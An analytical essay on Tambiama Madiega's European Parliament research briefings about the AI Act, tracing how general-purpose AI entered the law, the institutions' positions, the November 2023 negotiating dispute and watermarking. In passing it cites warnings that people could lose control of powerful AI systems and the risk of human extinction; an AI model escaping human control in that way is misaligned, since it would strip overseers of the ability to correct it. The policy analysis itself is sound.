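# Tambiama Madiega's European Parliament briefings on the AI Act and general-purpose AI

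## The author, the research service and the documents

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on the supply and use of AI systems. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Throughout those three years, the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research service, kept a briefing on the bill up to date for the Parliament's members. Tambiama Madiega, a policy analyst at the EPRS, wrote all four editions. He also wrote shorter papers on single questions, including general-purpose AI, which is technology such as ChatGPT that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

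Little about Madiega is public beyond his papers. The OECD's *Tambiama Andre Madiega* page has a short, undated biography that he supplied for a meeting of parliamentarians. It says he specialises in digital topics, listing e-commerce, telecoms and internet regulation, and intellectual property but not AI, and mentions a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence. His papers place him in the Members' Research Service, a department of EPRS. He appears to have no public AI papers from 2025 or 2026, and other analysts have taken up the subject. *AI and copyright* (Marcelin and Cassetti, 2025) covers the data that companies use to train general-purpose models, and *The debate on AI and jobs* (Pape, 2026) covers the labour market. It is unclear whether Madiega has moved to other subjects or left the service.

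### EPRS and its disclaimer

The Parliament set up the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) in 2013, which gave it its own analysts to monitor the other EU institutions. According to its *About EPRS* page, the service's mission is to give members, their staff and, where appropriate, committees "independent, objective and authoritative analysis" of EU policy. It follows every substantial bill through each stage of the procedure. EPRS publishes nearly 1,000 documents a year in a few standard formats. Dunn (2016), in *European Parliament Research Service EPRS*, gave their usual lengths: two pages for an "At a glance" note, up to 12 for a briefing and up to 36 for an in-depth analysis. Madiega has written in all three formats.

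Every edition of his AI Act briefing ends with the same notice. EPRS addresses the document to members and staff of the Parliament as background material for their work. The author is solely responsible for the content, and readers should not take any opinion in it as an official position of the Parliament.

A sentence from one of these papers is not the Parliament's view, even though the Parliament publishes it on its own website, and usually it is not Madiega's view either. He is responsible for the accuracy of the content and the choice of material, but he does not necessarily agree with the people he cites. In the first edition, *Artificial intelligence act* (2021), Madiega attributes the complaint that the proposal "lacks effective enforcement structures" to Martin Ebers and other members of the Robotics and AI Law Society.

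A few sentences are not attributed to anyone, which makes them harder to interpret. In the same edition, Madiega wrote that existing laws on fundamental rights, safety and consumer protection "appear insufficient to tackle the risks posed by AI technologies", and that the Commission was therefore proposing new rules. This could be his own judgment or a summary of the Commission's. The endnote cites a Commission communication, which suggests the latter, and he dropped the clause from the next edition. In all four editions, he wrote that the Parliament was "leading the EU-level debate" when it called for AI rules in 2017. A Council official might have put that differently. The phrase is a small sign that the research service belongs to the Parliament, and probably reveals little about Madiega's own opinions.

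### How the EU made this law

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council (the governments of the member states) have equal power. The Commission, the EU's executive, first proposes a law. In the Council, the member states then agree on a common position, the "general approach". In the Parliament, committees amend the draft under a lead member called a rapporteur, and the full Parliament votes on a negotiating position. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then work out a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. The Parliament and the Council must each adopt that text.

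The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The trilogues ran from that June to a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The Parliament adopted the final text in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it in May.

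Madiega wrote the first of his four editions when only the Commission had set out its position, the second just after the Parliament's vote of June 2023, the third between the provisional agreement and the final vote, and the fourth once the law was in force.

### The four risk levels of the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal set duties according to the risk an AI system poses. In the first edition, Madiega laid out the four risk levels beneath a pyramid diagram.

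The proposal banned uses of AI in the highest risk category, called unacceptable risk. One example is social scoring, in which public authorities rate people on their behaviour or character.

High-risk systems could go on the market only after meeting requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A system could be high-risk either as a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it served one of eight areas listed in an annex. These areas included education, law enforcement and employment, which covered systems that help employers manage workers. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) had to carry out a conformity assessment to check that it met the requirements. Providers would do this check themselves for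 everything in the annex except remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, which required an outside body.

Limited-risk systems had only transparency duties. Chatbots are the usual example, since people should know they are talking to a machine. All other systems counted as low or minimal risk and had no new duties; in the later editions, Madiega gives the spam filter as an example. Fines for breaking the rules ran up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

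A system's place on this scale depends on its use. The same image-recognition software might be minimal risk in a photo album and high risk at a border crossing. General-purpose AI became a problem for the bill because a model that a company supplies for no particular use has no obvious place on the scale.

### The template of a briefing, and what became of the old editions

The AI Act paper belongs to the EPRS series "EU Legislation in Progress", whose briefings have a fixed layout. The paper's first edition opens with a one-paragraph overview and a box that names the committee, the rapporteur and the next step in the procedure. It then has an introduction and sections on the starting positions of the Parliament and the Council, the Commission's preparatory work and the changes the proposal would bring, which is the longest section. Short entries cover the EU's advisory committees and the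 national parliaments. Madiega then reports the views of stakeholders (companies, lobby groups, campaigners) and academics under separate headings. The final section covers the state of the legislative process and is followed by a reading list and endnotes.

The two opinion sections take up nearly three of the twelve pages and give the author the most choice over what to include. Madiega acknowledges in an endnote that the stakeholder section is not exhaustive and is meant to give "a flavour of the debate". His selection in the 2021 edition looks careful. He names five business voices: the Big Data Value Association, AmCham, the European Enterprises Alliance, the European Digital SME Alliance and the Centre for Data Innovation, which he describes as representing large online platforms. He also names five civil society and consumer groups: AccessNow, AlgorithmWatch, EDRi, Climate Change AI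 and the consumer organisation BEUC. He reports the Centre for Data Innovation's estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, and immediately adds that researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies dispute such figures.

Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the second edition, no longer names EDRi, and the third, Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), also drops AccessNow, leaving three named groups alongside the five business voices. He more likely made these cuts to save space than because his sympathies had changed. EDRi's demand for limits on biometric surveillance stayed in the text, attributed to "civil rights organisations". Counts like these can support claims about what a reader of the briefing would have learned, but they are weak evidence of what Madiega thought.

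The briefings also followed the template less closely over time. In the third edition, Madiega moved the starting positions into the introduction and put the stakeholder section into the past tense. The fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence act* (September 2024), has a long account of the final text and a closing section on the latest issues in the policy debate. But its stakeholder comments are still those on the Commission's 2021 draft, and the €31 billion estimate, from a 2021 study, still covers "the next five years". Anyone who reads only this edition could mistake these for reactions to the law as adopted.

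Most people will open the last edition, because EPRS gives every edition the same number, PE 698.792, and publishes each new one at the same address as the old. The *Artificial intelligence act* page in the European Parliament's Think Tank, the online library of its research, has a reference number from 2021 but describes only the fourth edition. Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2021), a post on the EPRS blog dated 18 November 2021, now opens with the signing of the Act in June 2024; a line under the picture gives the date of the update. A footnote citing "Madiega 2021" may therefore lead to text that he wrote almost three years later.

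Earlier wording survives mainly in copies that other people made. A copy of the first edition is on the website of Venice International University, one of the second is among the exhibits on a site of the American Inns of Court, a lawyers' association, and one of the third is with an Italian newsletter on Substack. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a reading list, also reprints the first edition's overview. Madiega called the duties on limited-risk systems "very light transparency obligations" in the first two overviews, but "information and transparency requirements" from the third edition on, a change that readers cannot see from the current page alone.

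### The papers

Apart from the running briefing, Madiega wrote on facial recognition with Hendrik Mildebrath, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new AI systems), on the marking of AI-generated content and, with R. Ilnicki, on AI investment. *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023) covers a companion bill, the Commission's September 2022 proposal on compensation for damage that AI systems cause. His note on general-purpose AI (Madiega, 2023) came a month later.

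| Date | Title | Format and number | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | *Regulating facial recognition in the EU* | In-depth analysis, PE 698.021 | Madiega and Mildebrath |
| November 2021 | *Artificial intelligence act*, first edition | Briefing, PE 698.792 | Madiega |
| March or June 2022 | *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* | Briefing, PE 733.544 | Madiega |
| February 2023 | *Artificial intelligence liability directive* | Briefing, PE 739.342 | Madiega |
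| March 2023 | *General-purpose artificial intelligence* | At a glance, PE 745.708 | Madiega |
| June 2023 | *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* | At a glance, PE 747.926 | Madiega |
| June 2023 | *Artificial intelligence act*, second edition | Briefing, PE 698.792 | Madiega |
| December 2023 | *Generative AI and watermarking* | Briefing, PE 757.583 | Madiega |
| March 2024 | *Artificial intelligence act*, third edition | Briefing, PE 698.792 | Madiega |
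| 2024 | *AI investment: EU and global indicators* | At a glance, PE 760.392 | Madiega and Ilnicki |
| September 2024 | *Artificial intelligence act*, fourth edition | Briefing, PE 698.792 | Madiega |

The sandboxes paper has two dates because the Parliament lists it under March 2022 in the fourth edition's bibliography and under June 2022 on the Legislative Train, its online tracker of bills. The second edition also has two dates for the Council's general approach. Madiega put it in December 2021 in the overview and, correctly, in December 2022 in the body.

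Madiega signed the October 2023 version of the Legislative Train's page on the AI Act, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Maria Niestadt, also of the Members' Research Service, signed the current version, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, which covers events through the Act's entry into force. The page on the liability bill, De Luca's *AI liability directive*, lists Madiega's briefing among its further reading.

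Much of the text on the AI Act page stayed the same when the named author changed. Its opening sentence, on the "strong potential" of AI to bring benefits to society and the economy, is almost identical under Madiega and Niestadt, and had already appeared in the unsigned reading list of February 2022. EPRS analysts evidently reuse one another's prose. For a stock sentence like this, the name at the foot of the page shows who was responsible for the document at the time, not necessarily who first wrote the words.

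## November 2021 to March 2023: general-purpose AI enters the briefings

### The first edition

Madiega wrote nothing about general-purpose models in his November 2021 briefing on the Commission's proposal, because the proposal had nothing on them. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) begins its history of the amendments on the subject with a draft that the Slovenian presidency of the Council put forward on 29 November 2021, eleven days after the briefing appeared on the EPRS blog. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but such models were not yet part of the negotiations.

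The subject comes up only in two remarks from stakeholders. The Big Data Value Association asked how the law would treat the components of larger AI systems, such as those pre-trained by another manufacturer. The European Enterprises Alliance complained that it was generally unclear who in the AI value chain (the companies that develop, supply and use a system) was responsible for what. It saw a particular difficulty for suppliers of general-purpose application programming interfaces (APIs) and open-source models, because their customers might use a model for something high-risk that the supplier had never intended. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's servers, while an open-source model is one that anyone can download and change.

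Both remarks came from business. The Alliance was worried on behalf of suppliers, who could not tell what they would be responsible for. Sixteen months later, Madiega reported the opposite worry, that suppliers would not be held responsible for anything.

Most of the 2021 debate, as Madiega presents it, was about other things, including how to define AI. The Commission had defined an AI system as software built with any technique on an annexed list, which included statistical and logic-based methods as well as machine learning. The Big Data Value Association objected that this would cover even the simplest search and sorting algorithms. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and her co-authors wanted the law to cover every computational system in a high-risk field, whether or not it counted as AI. A large language model is AI under any of these definitions, so the dispute did little to settle how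 the law should treat one.

Two text boxes deal only with biometrics. The proposal would have banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a general ban on automated recognition of human features in such places, and BEUC wanted limits on private companies too. Critics also objected that most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that this would let providers declare most systems compliant more or less as they pleased. Several academics pointed out that people affected by an AI system would have no right to complain to the supervising authority or to sue over a breach.

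The Centre for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act would cost €31 billion and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Madiega gives neither the critics' reasons for disputing such estimates nor a figure of their own, so readers cannot judge who is right.

### The gap that intended purpose leaves

Outside product safety law, whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider supplies it. Suppose that a company develops a language model and sells access through an API. One customer builds an app that writes poems, and another builds a tool that scores job applicants' CVs for employers. Both uses are among those that Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, list for ChatGPT. Under the 2021 proposal, the duties would have fallen like this:

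| | Poetry app | Tool that screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Company that makes the model | None | None |
| Company that builds the product | None, or a duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine if the app works as a chatbot | All the duties of a high-risk provider, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database |
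| Business that uses the product | None | The employer follows the instructions, keeps records and watches for serious malfunctions |

Engler and Renda explain that, in the first row, the model company counts as a provider, but its model has no intended purpose and so cannot be high-risk. If the customer retrains the model for its own task, that probably counts as a "substantial modification", which is another reason the duties would fall on the customer. Engler and Renda conclude that model developers would "usually, perhaps almost always" have escaped the Act, although no clause exempted them.

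The screening tool is still regulated, but its builder must meet the high-risk requirements with a model it can only query through an API. Engler and Renda thought this would be very difficult and sometimes "functionally impossible", because the builder cannot examine the model and pays for every test. If the model has learned from its training data to mark down women's CVs, every other customer gets the same bias. The company that trained the model is best placed to correct it but has no duty to do so.

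The draft also had a smaller gap, in that it did not clearly cover the repurposing of a system that had not been high-risk before. On a strict reading, a company that resold the poetry app unchanged for screening applicants might not have become a high-risk provider either. Engler and Renda doubted that the Commission meant this. Under the adopted Act, whoever modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

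### The note of March 2023

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recall in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT took EU legislators by surprise. Four months after ChatGPT's release, Madiega (2023) published *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, an At a glance note devoted to the subject. It covers the meaning of the term, the products, the concerns and the state of the AI Act.

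Madiega divides AI into "artificial narrow intelligence", which performs specific tasks, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning machines that can handle a wide range of intelligent tasks, think abstractly and adapt to new situations. He then describes general-purpose AI, or foundation models, as "a new wave of AGI technologies". The rest of his description is sound. He says developers train these models on broad, unlabelled data, and other companies can adapt them to different tasks with little further training. He dates ChatGPT to December 2022, but OpenAI released it on 30 November.

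He first lists three concerns about the models themselves: their size, their opacity and their potential to develop capabilities their makers did not intend. The wording closely follows *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023). He then lists the documented risks of language models: discrimination and stereotypes, toxic language, exposure of personal data, false information, more effective disinformation, and users who trust the system too much. GPT-4, released two weeks earlier, could write convincing but subtly false text and had become better at giving illicit advice. He also raises questions about copyright, education, the creative industries, jobs, liability and the concentration of the technology in a few companies.

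The list is good for a two-page briefing, but Madiega does not group the risks. A few months later, Maham and Küspert (2023) grouped them in *Governing General Purpose AI* into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. This grouping is more useful to a legislator because the three kinds of risk have different remedies. For example, a developer can test a model for false answers before release, but no such test will show how the model affects the labour market.

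Madiega gives the call for a pause one sentence, reporting that AI experts want to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He does not name the source, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had published about a week earlier. He also leaves out the letter's specific reasons and any reply to it, so members of the Parliament would have learned little from the note about why anyone wanted a pause. One of the letter's concerns was that people could lose control of such systems, a risk missing from Madiega's own list.

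In the opening paragraph Madiega writes, without attributing the view to anyone, that lawmakers "need to strike a delicate balance" between fostering deployment and ensuring adequate safeguards. This is probably the line that most people read, because it also closes the summary on the European Parliament's *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (2023) page. It presupposes that the EU should promote these technologies and leaves open only how many conditions to attach, although it sounds neutral. This framing leaves out the pause. It also leaves out safeguards that help deployment, though Küspert and colleagues hoped that the right rules would make trustworthiness a competitive advantage.

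### What the four proposals asked of a model provider

On the AI Act, Madiega reports the scientists' warning that classification by intended purpose would create a loophole for general-purpose systems. He mentions only briefly that the Council wanted the Act to consider these systems, although its December 2022 position already had articles on them. He then summarises four proposals, which he attributes to academics who favour including general-purpose AI in the Act, though two of them, Engler and Renda, worked at think tanks (the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies). More importantly, the original proposals differ on how much to require of the company that makes the model.

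Helberger and Diakopoulos made the most extensive demands. They thought it too late to impose duties only once a customer puts a model to a high-risk use, because any bias or unlawfully obtained data would already have spread into many applications. They also objected to the Council's text, which let a provider opt out by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. But they thought treating every such model as high-risk might over-regulate, so they proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties. These would probably have covered "extraction fairness", which concerns whether the people whose work went into the training data knew, agreed and received credit or payment. Providers of very large models would also have had to monitor and reduce systemic risks regularly, as the largest online platforms must under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services.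 Madiega reports the category and the monitoring but omits their third recommendation, that regulators should scrutinise the contract terms between model providers and users, which already listed forbidden uses.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that the law should generally regulate the application rather than the pre-trained model. They thought it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT's developers to foresee every high-risk use. Under their proposal, whoever deployed a model to score CVs would carry the high-risk duties, including risk management. The developer would have to follow non-discrimination rules for its training data, publish performance figures and any harmful-speech problems found in pre-training, and cooperate with deployers. They suggested modelling this cooperation on pre-trial discovery in American courts, to balance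 access to information against trade secrets. Parts of the DSA's rules on content moderation would also apply.

Madiega shortens the main part of this to "obligations regarding transparency, risk management and non-discrimination" but does not say who would bear them, which is the only point in dispute over the screening tool.

Küspert and colleagues put five questions to legislators rather than drafting a set of duties. Their firmest demand was that requirements on design, quality and reliability should be the same whether a provider releases its model through an API or as open source, since they argued that unequal requirements would distort the market. They wanted only the methods of checking compliance to vary with the business model, and they left open what the requirements should contain. Madiega mentions the flexible compliance methods but leaves out the demand for equal requirements,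 which was the substance of the proposal.

Engler and Renda wrote before ChatGPT existed and proposed the lightest obligations. They wanted to place each duty on the party that could most easily prevent the harm. A model provider would state which uses it intended and which it considered unsafe, and could sign a voluntary code of conduct. They said the Act should discourage API access for high-risk uses without banning it. It could require the model provider to keep working with its customers after the product went on sale, or encourage the provider to hand over the model itself with full documentation.

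They also recommended exempting anyone who puts a model online as free and open-source software, but Madiega leaves this out. The exemption conflicts directly with the equal treatment that Küspert and colleagues wanted. The Future of Life Institute, which Madiega names separately as a stakeholder in favour of including general-purpose AI, helped to fund the study. The recommendations are mild, so the funding probably explains little about them, but a reader of the note could easily assume that the study and the Institute were unconnected.

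### General-purpose AI is not AGI

The weakest step in the note is classifying ChatGPT as a kind of AGI, a term that usually means something much stronger. *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (2023) defines AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task as a human would, or better, and a general-purpose system as one that can handle a range of tasks it wasn't specifically designed for.

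Madiega could have found the distinction between general-purpose AI and AGI in a study he cites. Engler and Renda wrote that general-purpose AI "does not suggest that the model can do any task", and that its versatility was no reason to expect AGI soon. Their examples were PaLM, a Google language model that could not recommend films, and DeepMind's Gato, which could perform only 604 tasks. Later models can do far more, but the distinction still holds because a model can be general-purpose without matching human ability.

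Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022), in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a definition that avoids AGI. According to the OECD.AI post *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a system qualifies if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a range of distinct tasks, including some for which its developers did not intentionally and specifically train it. A face-recognition model used by both police and shops does not qualify, because it still performs only one task.

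Other writers besides Madiega confused general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 law paper, discusses the Council's definition of general-purpose AI under the heading of AGI. McElligott's article for a law firm, *ChatGPT and the EU AI Act*, abbreviates "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" as "AGI".

The confusion matters most to legislators when they draft the definition that decides who has duties. If the Act had covered machines that "think abstractly", any provider could have argued that its model did not, and regulators had no agreed test to prove otherwise. Even without that problem, 13% of EU start-ups in a survey cited in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) were unsure whether the draft definition covered their products. The adopted definition, which *Comparative Global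 AI Regulation* (2024) reproduces, requires that a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and does not mention human-level ability.

The note could also have misled a member who compared it with the Council's drafts. Madiega gives image and speech recognition as examples of narrow AI, whereas the Council listed them as examples of what a general-purpose system does.

The confusion does not affect the case for closing the gap, because his list of risks concerns language models already in use and none of the four proposals depends on AGI. According to Küspert and colleagues, by early 2023 GPT-3 was running in more than 600 apps, which together had over 100 intended purposes. A model with that many uses could not be classified by intended purpose, regardless of how far it was from human ability.

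## June to December 2023: the choices before the negotiators

In June 2023, Madiega wrote twice about what the EU institutions wanted to do about general-purpose AI. In *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*, Madiega (2023) briefed members before the plenary vote on a text that two committees had approved by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The second edition of the running briefing came out after the full Parliament had adopted its position, and it describes Parliament's amendments in almost the same words as the earlier note.

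### Three positions

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would regulate | AI systems, according to their intended purpose | Also general-purpose systems that may end up in high-risk uses | Also foundation models, before anyone builds them into a product |
| What the model's provider would owe | Nothing specific | Some of the requirements for high-risk systems, in adapted form | Risk assessment, documentation, registration and more, with extra duties for generative models |
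| Where the detailed rules would be | Nowhere | In later implementing acts | In the AI Act itself |

Madiega does not say in either paper that the Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. Readers have to infer this from the rules that the other two institutions added.

He also says little about the Council's position, only that it would impose requirements on general-purpose systems through implementing acts. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would apply certain high-risk requirements to these systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and specified how they would apply. The stated reason for this route was that the member states would "keep the final say". The Parliament can veto delegated acts but not implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the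 supervision of a committee of national officials. Madiega was writing for members of the Parliament, but he omits this point, which was probably the most useful thing he could have told them about the Council's position.

Timing explains part of the difference between the two positions. The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the Parliament had another six months to react. The second edition's overview wrongly dates the Council's position to December 2021, which makes the time between the two positions look a year longer than it was.

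### Parliament's layers

Madiega describes Parliament's approach as "layered". In the broadest layer, providers of all foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, meet some design, information and environmental requirements, and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design and train their models so that they do not produce illegal content, and publish information about copyrighted training data. Foundation model providers would also have to give downstream companies, such as one building a CV-screening tool on the model, the information they need for their own compliance.

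This is a fair summary of Parliament's Article 28b. The forum post *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation* reprints the article, which required "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use" for downstream providers. Madiega does not mention that the article also suspended the duty to save energy until technical standards existed. The draft also required a "sufficiently detailed summary" of copyrighted training data, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

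Two details could mislead readers. Madiega writes that generative models "use large language models" to make art and music, but many image and music generators are not language models, and Parliament's definition simply covered text, images, audio and video. More seriously, he reports that free and open-source AI components would be "largely exempted" from the Act, but Parliament's text excluded foundation models from that exemption. A company releasing one as open source would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Whether to treat open models equally was one of the main disagreements among the academics he had cited in March, and the second edition gives the impression that Parliament had chosen to exempt them.

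### The box on the policy debate

The second edition has a new text box on the latest issues in the debate, nearly all of them about general-purpose AI. Madiega writes that others, whom he does not name, had identified "a risk of over-regulation detrimental for investment" if lawmakers imposed overly stringent duties of risk assessment, mitigation and management on foundation models and on small companies. The order of the links in the box suggests that his sources were the paper by Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who wanted to regulate applications instead of models, and a report by DigitalEurope, the technology industry's trade association.

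Overly stringent duties are harmful by definition. Members needed to know whether the duties they had just voted for were too strict, and the box does not address that.

Madiega gives fears of catastrophe half a sentence, on concerns that AI poses "societal-scale risks similar to nuclear weapons". He links to a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed in May. The statement is about the risk of human extinction, but Madiega does not use the word "extinction". He joins these concerns to the calls for a pause with "while", as if the two were at odds, although the concerns are a main reason for the calls. A member who read only this box would understand the economic objection to strict rules reasonably well, but would learn almost nothing about the argument that the most capable models need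 special rules.

### How close the providers were to complying

In the box, Madiega also links to a study directly relevant to over-regulation but gives none of its results. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), the day after the plenary vote.

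The researchers found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's text and kept the 12 that outsiders could check from public information. Three concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. The draft did not say what would count as compliance, so the researchers wrote their own scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. Two researchers independently scored ten providers, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the whole team settled the differences.

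BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points. Among the better-known models, Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. Open models did well on disclosing data and computing resources, where EleutherAI got 19 out of 20. Closed models did better on deployment, with PaLM 2 scoring 11 out of 12.

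Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives 42 points, so the two providers together already did nearly everything on the list. But the list omits several of the most substantive duties because nobody outside the companies could assess them, and the researchers acknowledge that their scores understate the difficulty. They also did not estimate costs. The law firm Fieldfisher was much more pessimistic. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, its comment on the May draft, it said that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if that draft had been in force.

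I don't think either settles the question, but the Stanford scores are evidence that providers could meet at least the disclosure duties. A sentence on the scores would have balanced the warning about investment. The same researchers also suggested reserving some extra duties for the most influential providers, an idea similar to the one that later helped the negotiators reach agreement.

### The dispute of November 2023

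No new edition of the briefing appeared between June 2023 and March 2024. In his October entry on the Parliament's online tracker, Madiega lists trilogue meetings in June, July, September and October and says negotiations were ongoing. The later editions mention only "protracted negotiations". The negotiations nearly collapsed over foundation models in November.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, negotiated for the member states. On 7 November it proposed that the Commission alone should supervise foundation models, and that "high-impact" ones should undergo adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Two days later, some delegations at a Council working group objected to any regulation of foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement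 Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on 10 November because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

France and Germany led the opposition, arguing that European companies such as the French start-up Mistral would suffer. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told a conference reporter the following Wednesday that he would have given the Act a 0% or 10% chance on the day of the walkout, but was now back to 50%. The interview is in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

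Italy joined France and Germany in a joint paper, which Reuters reported in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023). The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could add them later if companies broke the code. The governments argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself.

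Hacker and his co-authors had made a similar argument, which has some force because nobody can foresee every use of a general model. Its weakness, which Engler and Renda had identified the year before, is that the company able to correct a bias would face no penalty for leaving it in place, even if a model card disclosed it.

The Parliament rejected the paper, but Table.Media expected binding rules to fall short of a qualified majority in the Council. Such a majority needs countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The three countries had almost half of it, so they could have blocked the deal with one more ally.

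The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency sent to the member states on 28 November, set out a compromise. It included binding duties on models in the law, as the Parliament wanted, but kept most of them light. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document it, inform downstream companies, respect copyright law, publish a summary of the training content and make AI-generated output detectable. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a higher threshold than in the Act as adopted. A model could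 also fall into the systemic-risk category if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Providers would have to show compliance, either by following a code of practice or in some other way. The three governments had wanted codes to replace legal duties, but got them as a way to meet those duties. The model cards also survived, in a footnote about a planned recital. The Parliament gave up more than its own papers might suggest. The draft contained no duty to prevent illegal content, and all that remained on energy use was a question about whether the codes might cover measuring it. But the training summary now covered all content, not just copyrighted works.

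IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that negotiators reached provisional terms on general-purpose AI early on 7 December. They then spent most of their remaining time on police use of AI.

Madiega had good reasons not to write about this while it was going on. EPRS updates these briefings at key stages of the procedure, which do not include a walkout. He would also have been describing a split among the governments his own institution was negotiating with, partly from papers with restricted circulation. Those reasons were much weaker by the third edition, and he had already linked to a Reuters story in the second. Readers of the later editions learn that providers can rely on codes of practice, but not that three governments had wanted codes and little else, which he could have explained in two sentences.

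### Watermarking

Madiega's other paper from December 2023, *Generative AI and watermarking*, dealt with one of the duties in the deal, making AI-generated content detectable. Its abstract says that meeting the new obligations "will likely require use of watermarking techniques", and that current techniques have strong limitations in implementation, accuracy and robustness.

A watermark in this sense is a signal that people cannot perceive but an algorithm can detect. An image generator can slightly change selected pixels, or hide a pattern in the random noise from which it builds the picture. For text, the usual method is to make the model favour certain words in a pattern that a detector can pick up statistically. The main alternative to watermarks is metadata, a label stored in the file alongside the content. Labels are easy to read but also easy to remove. The Commission's Joint Research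 Centre points out that they rarely work for chatbots, which return raw text with no file to hold them.

Robustness concerns whether a watermark survives editing or deliberate removal, and accuracy concerns the detector's mistakes. A false positive is human work that the detector labels as AI, which could be serious for a student or a journalist. Whittaker's summary of the briefing, *How do you know if content is AI-created?*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, mistakenly uses the term for AI content that passes for human work, which is a false negative.

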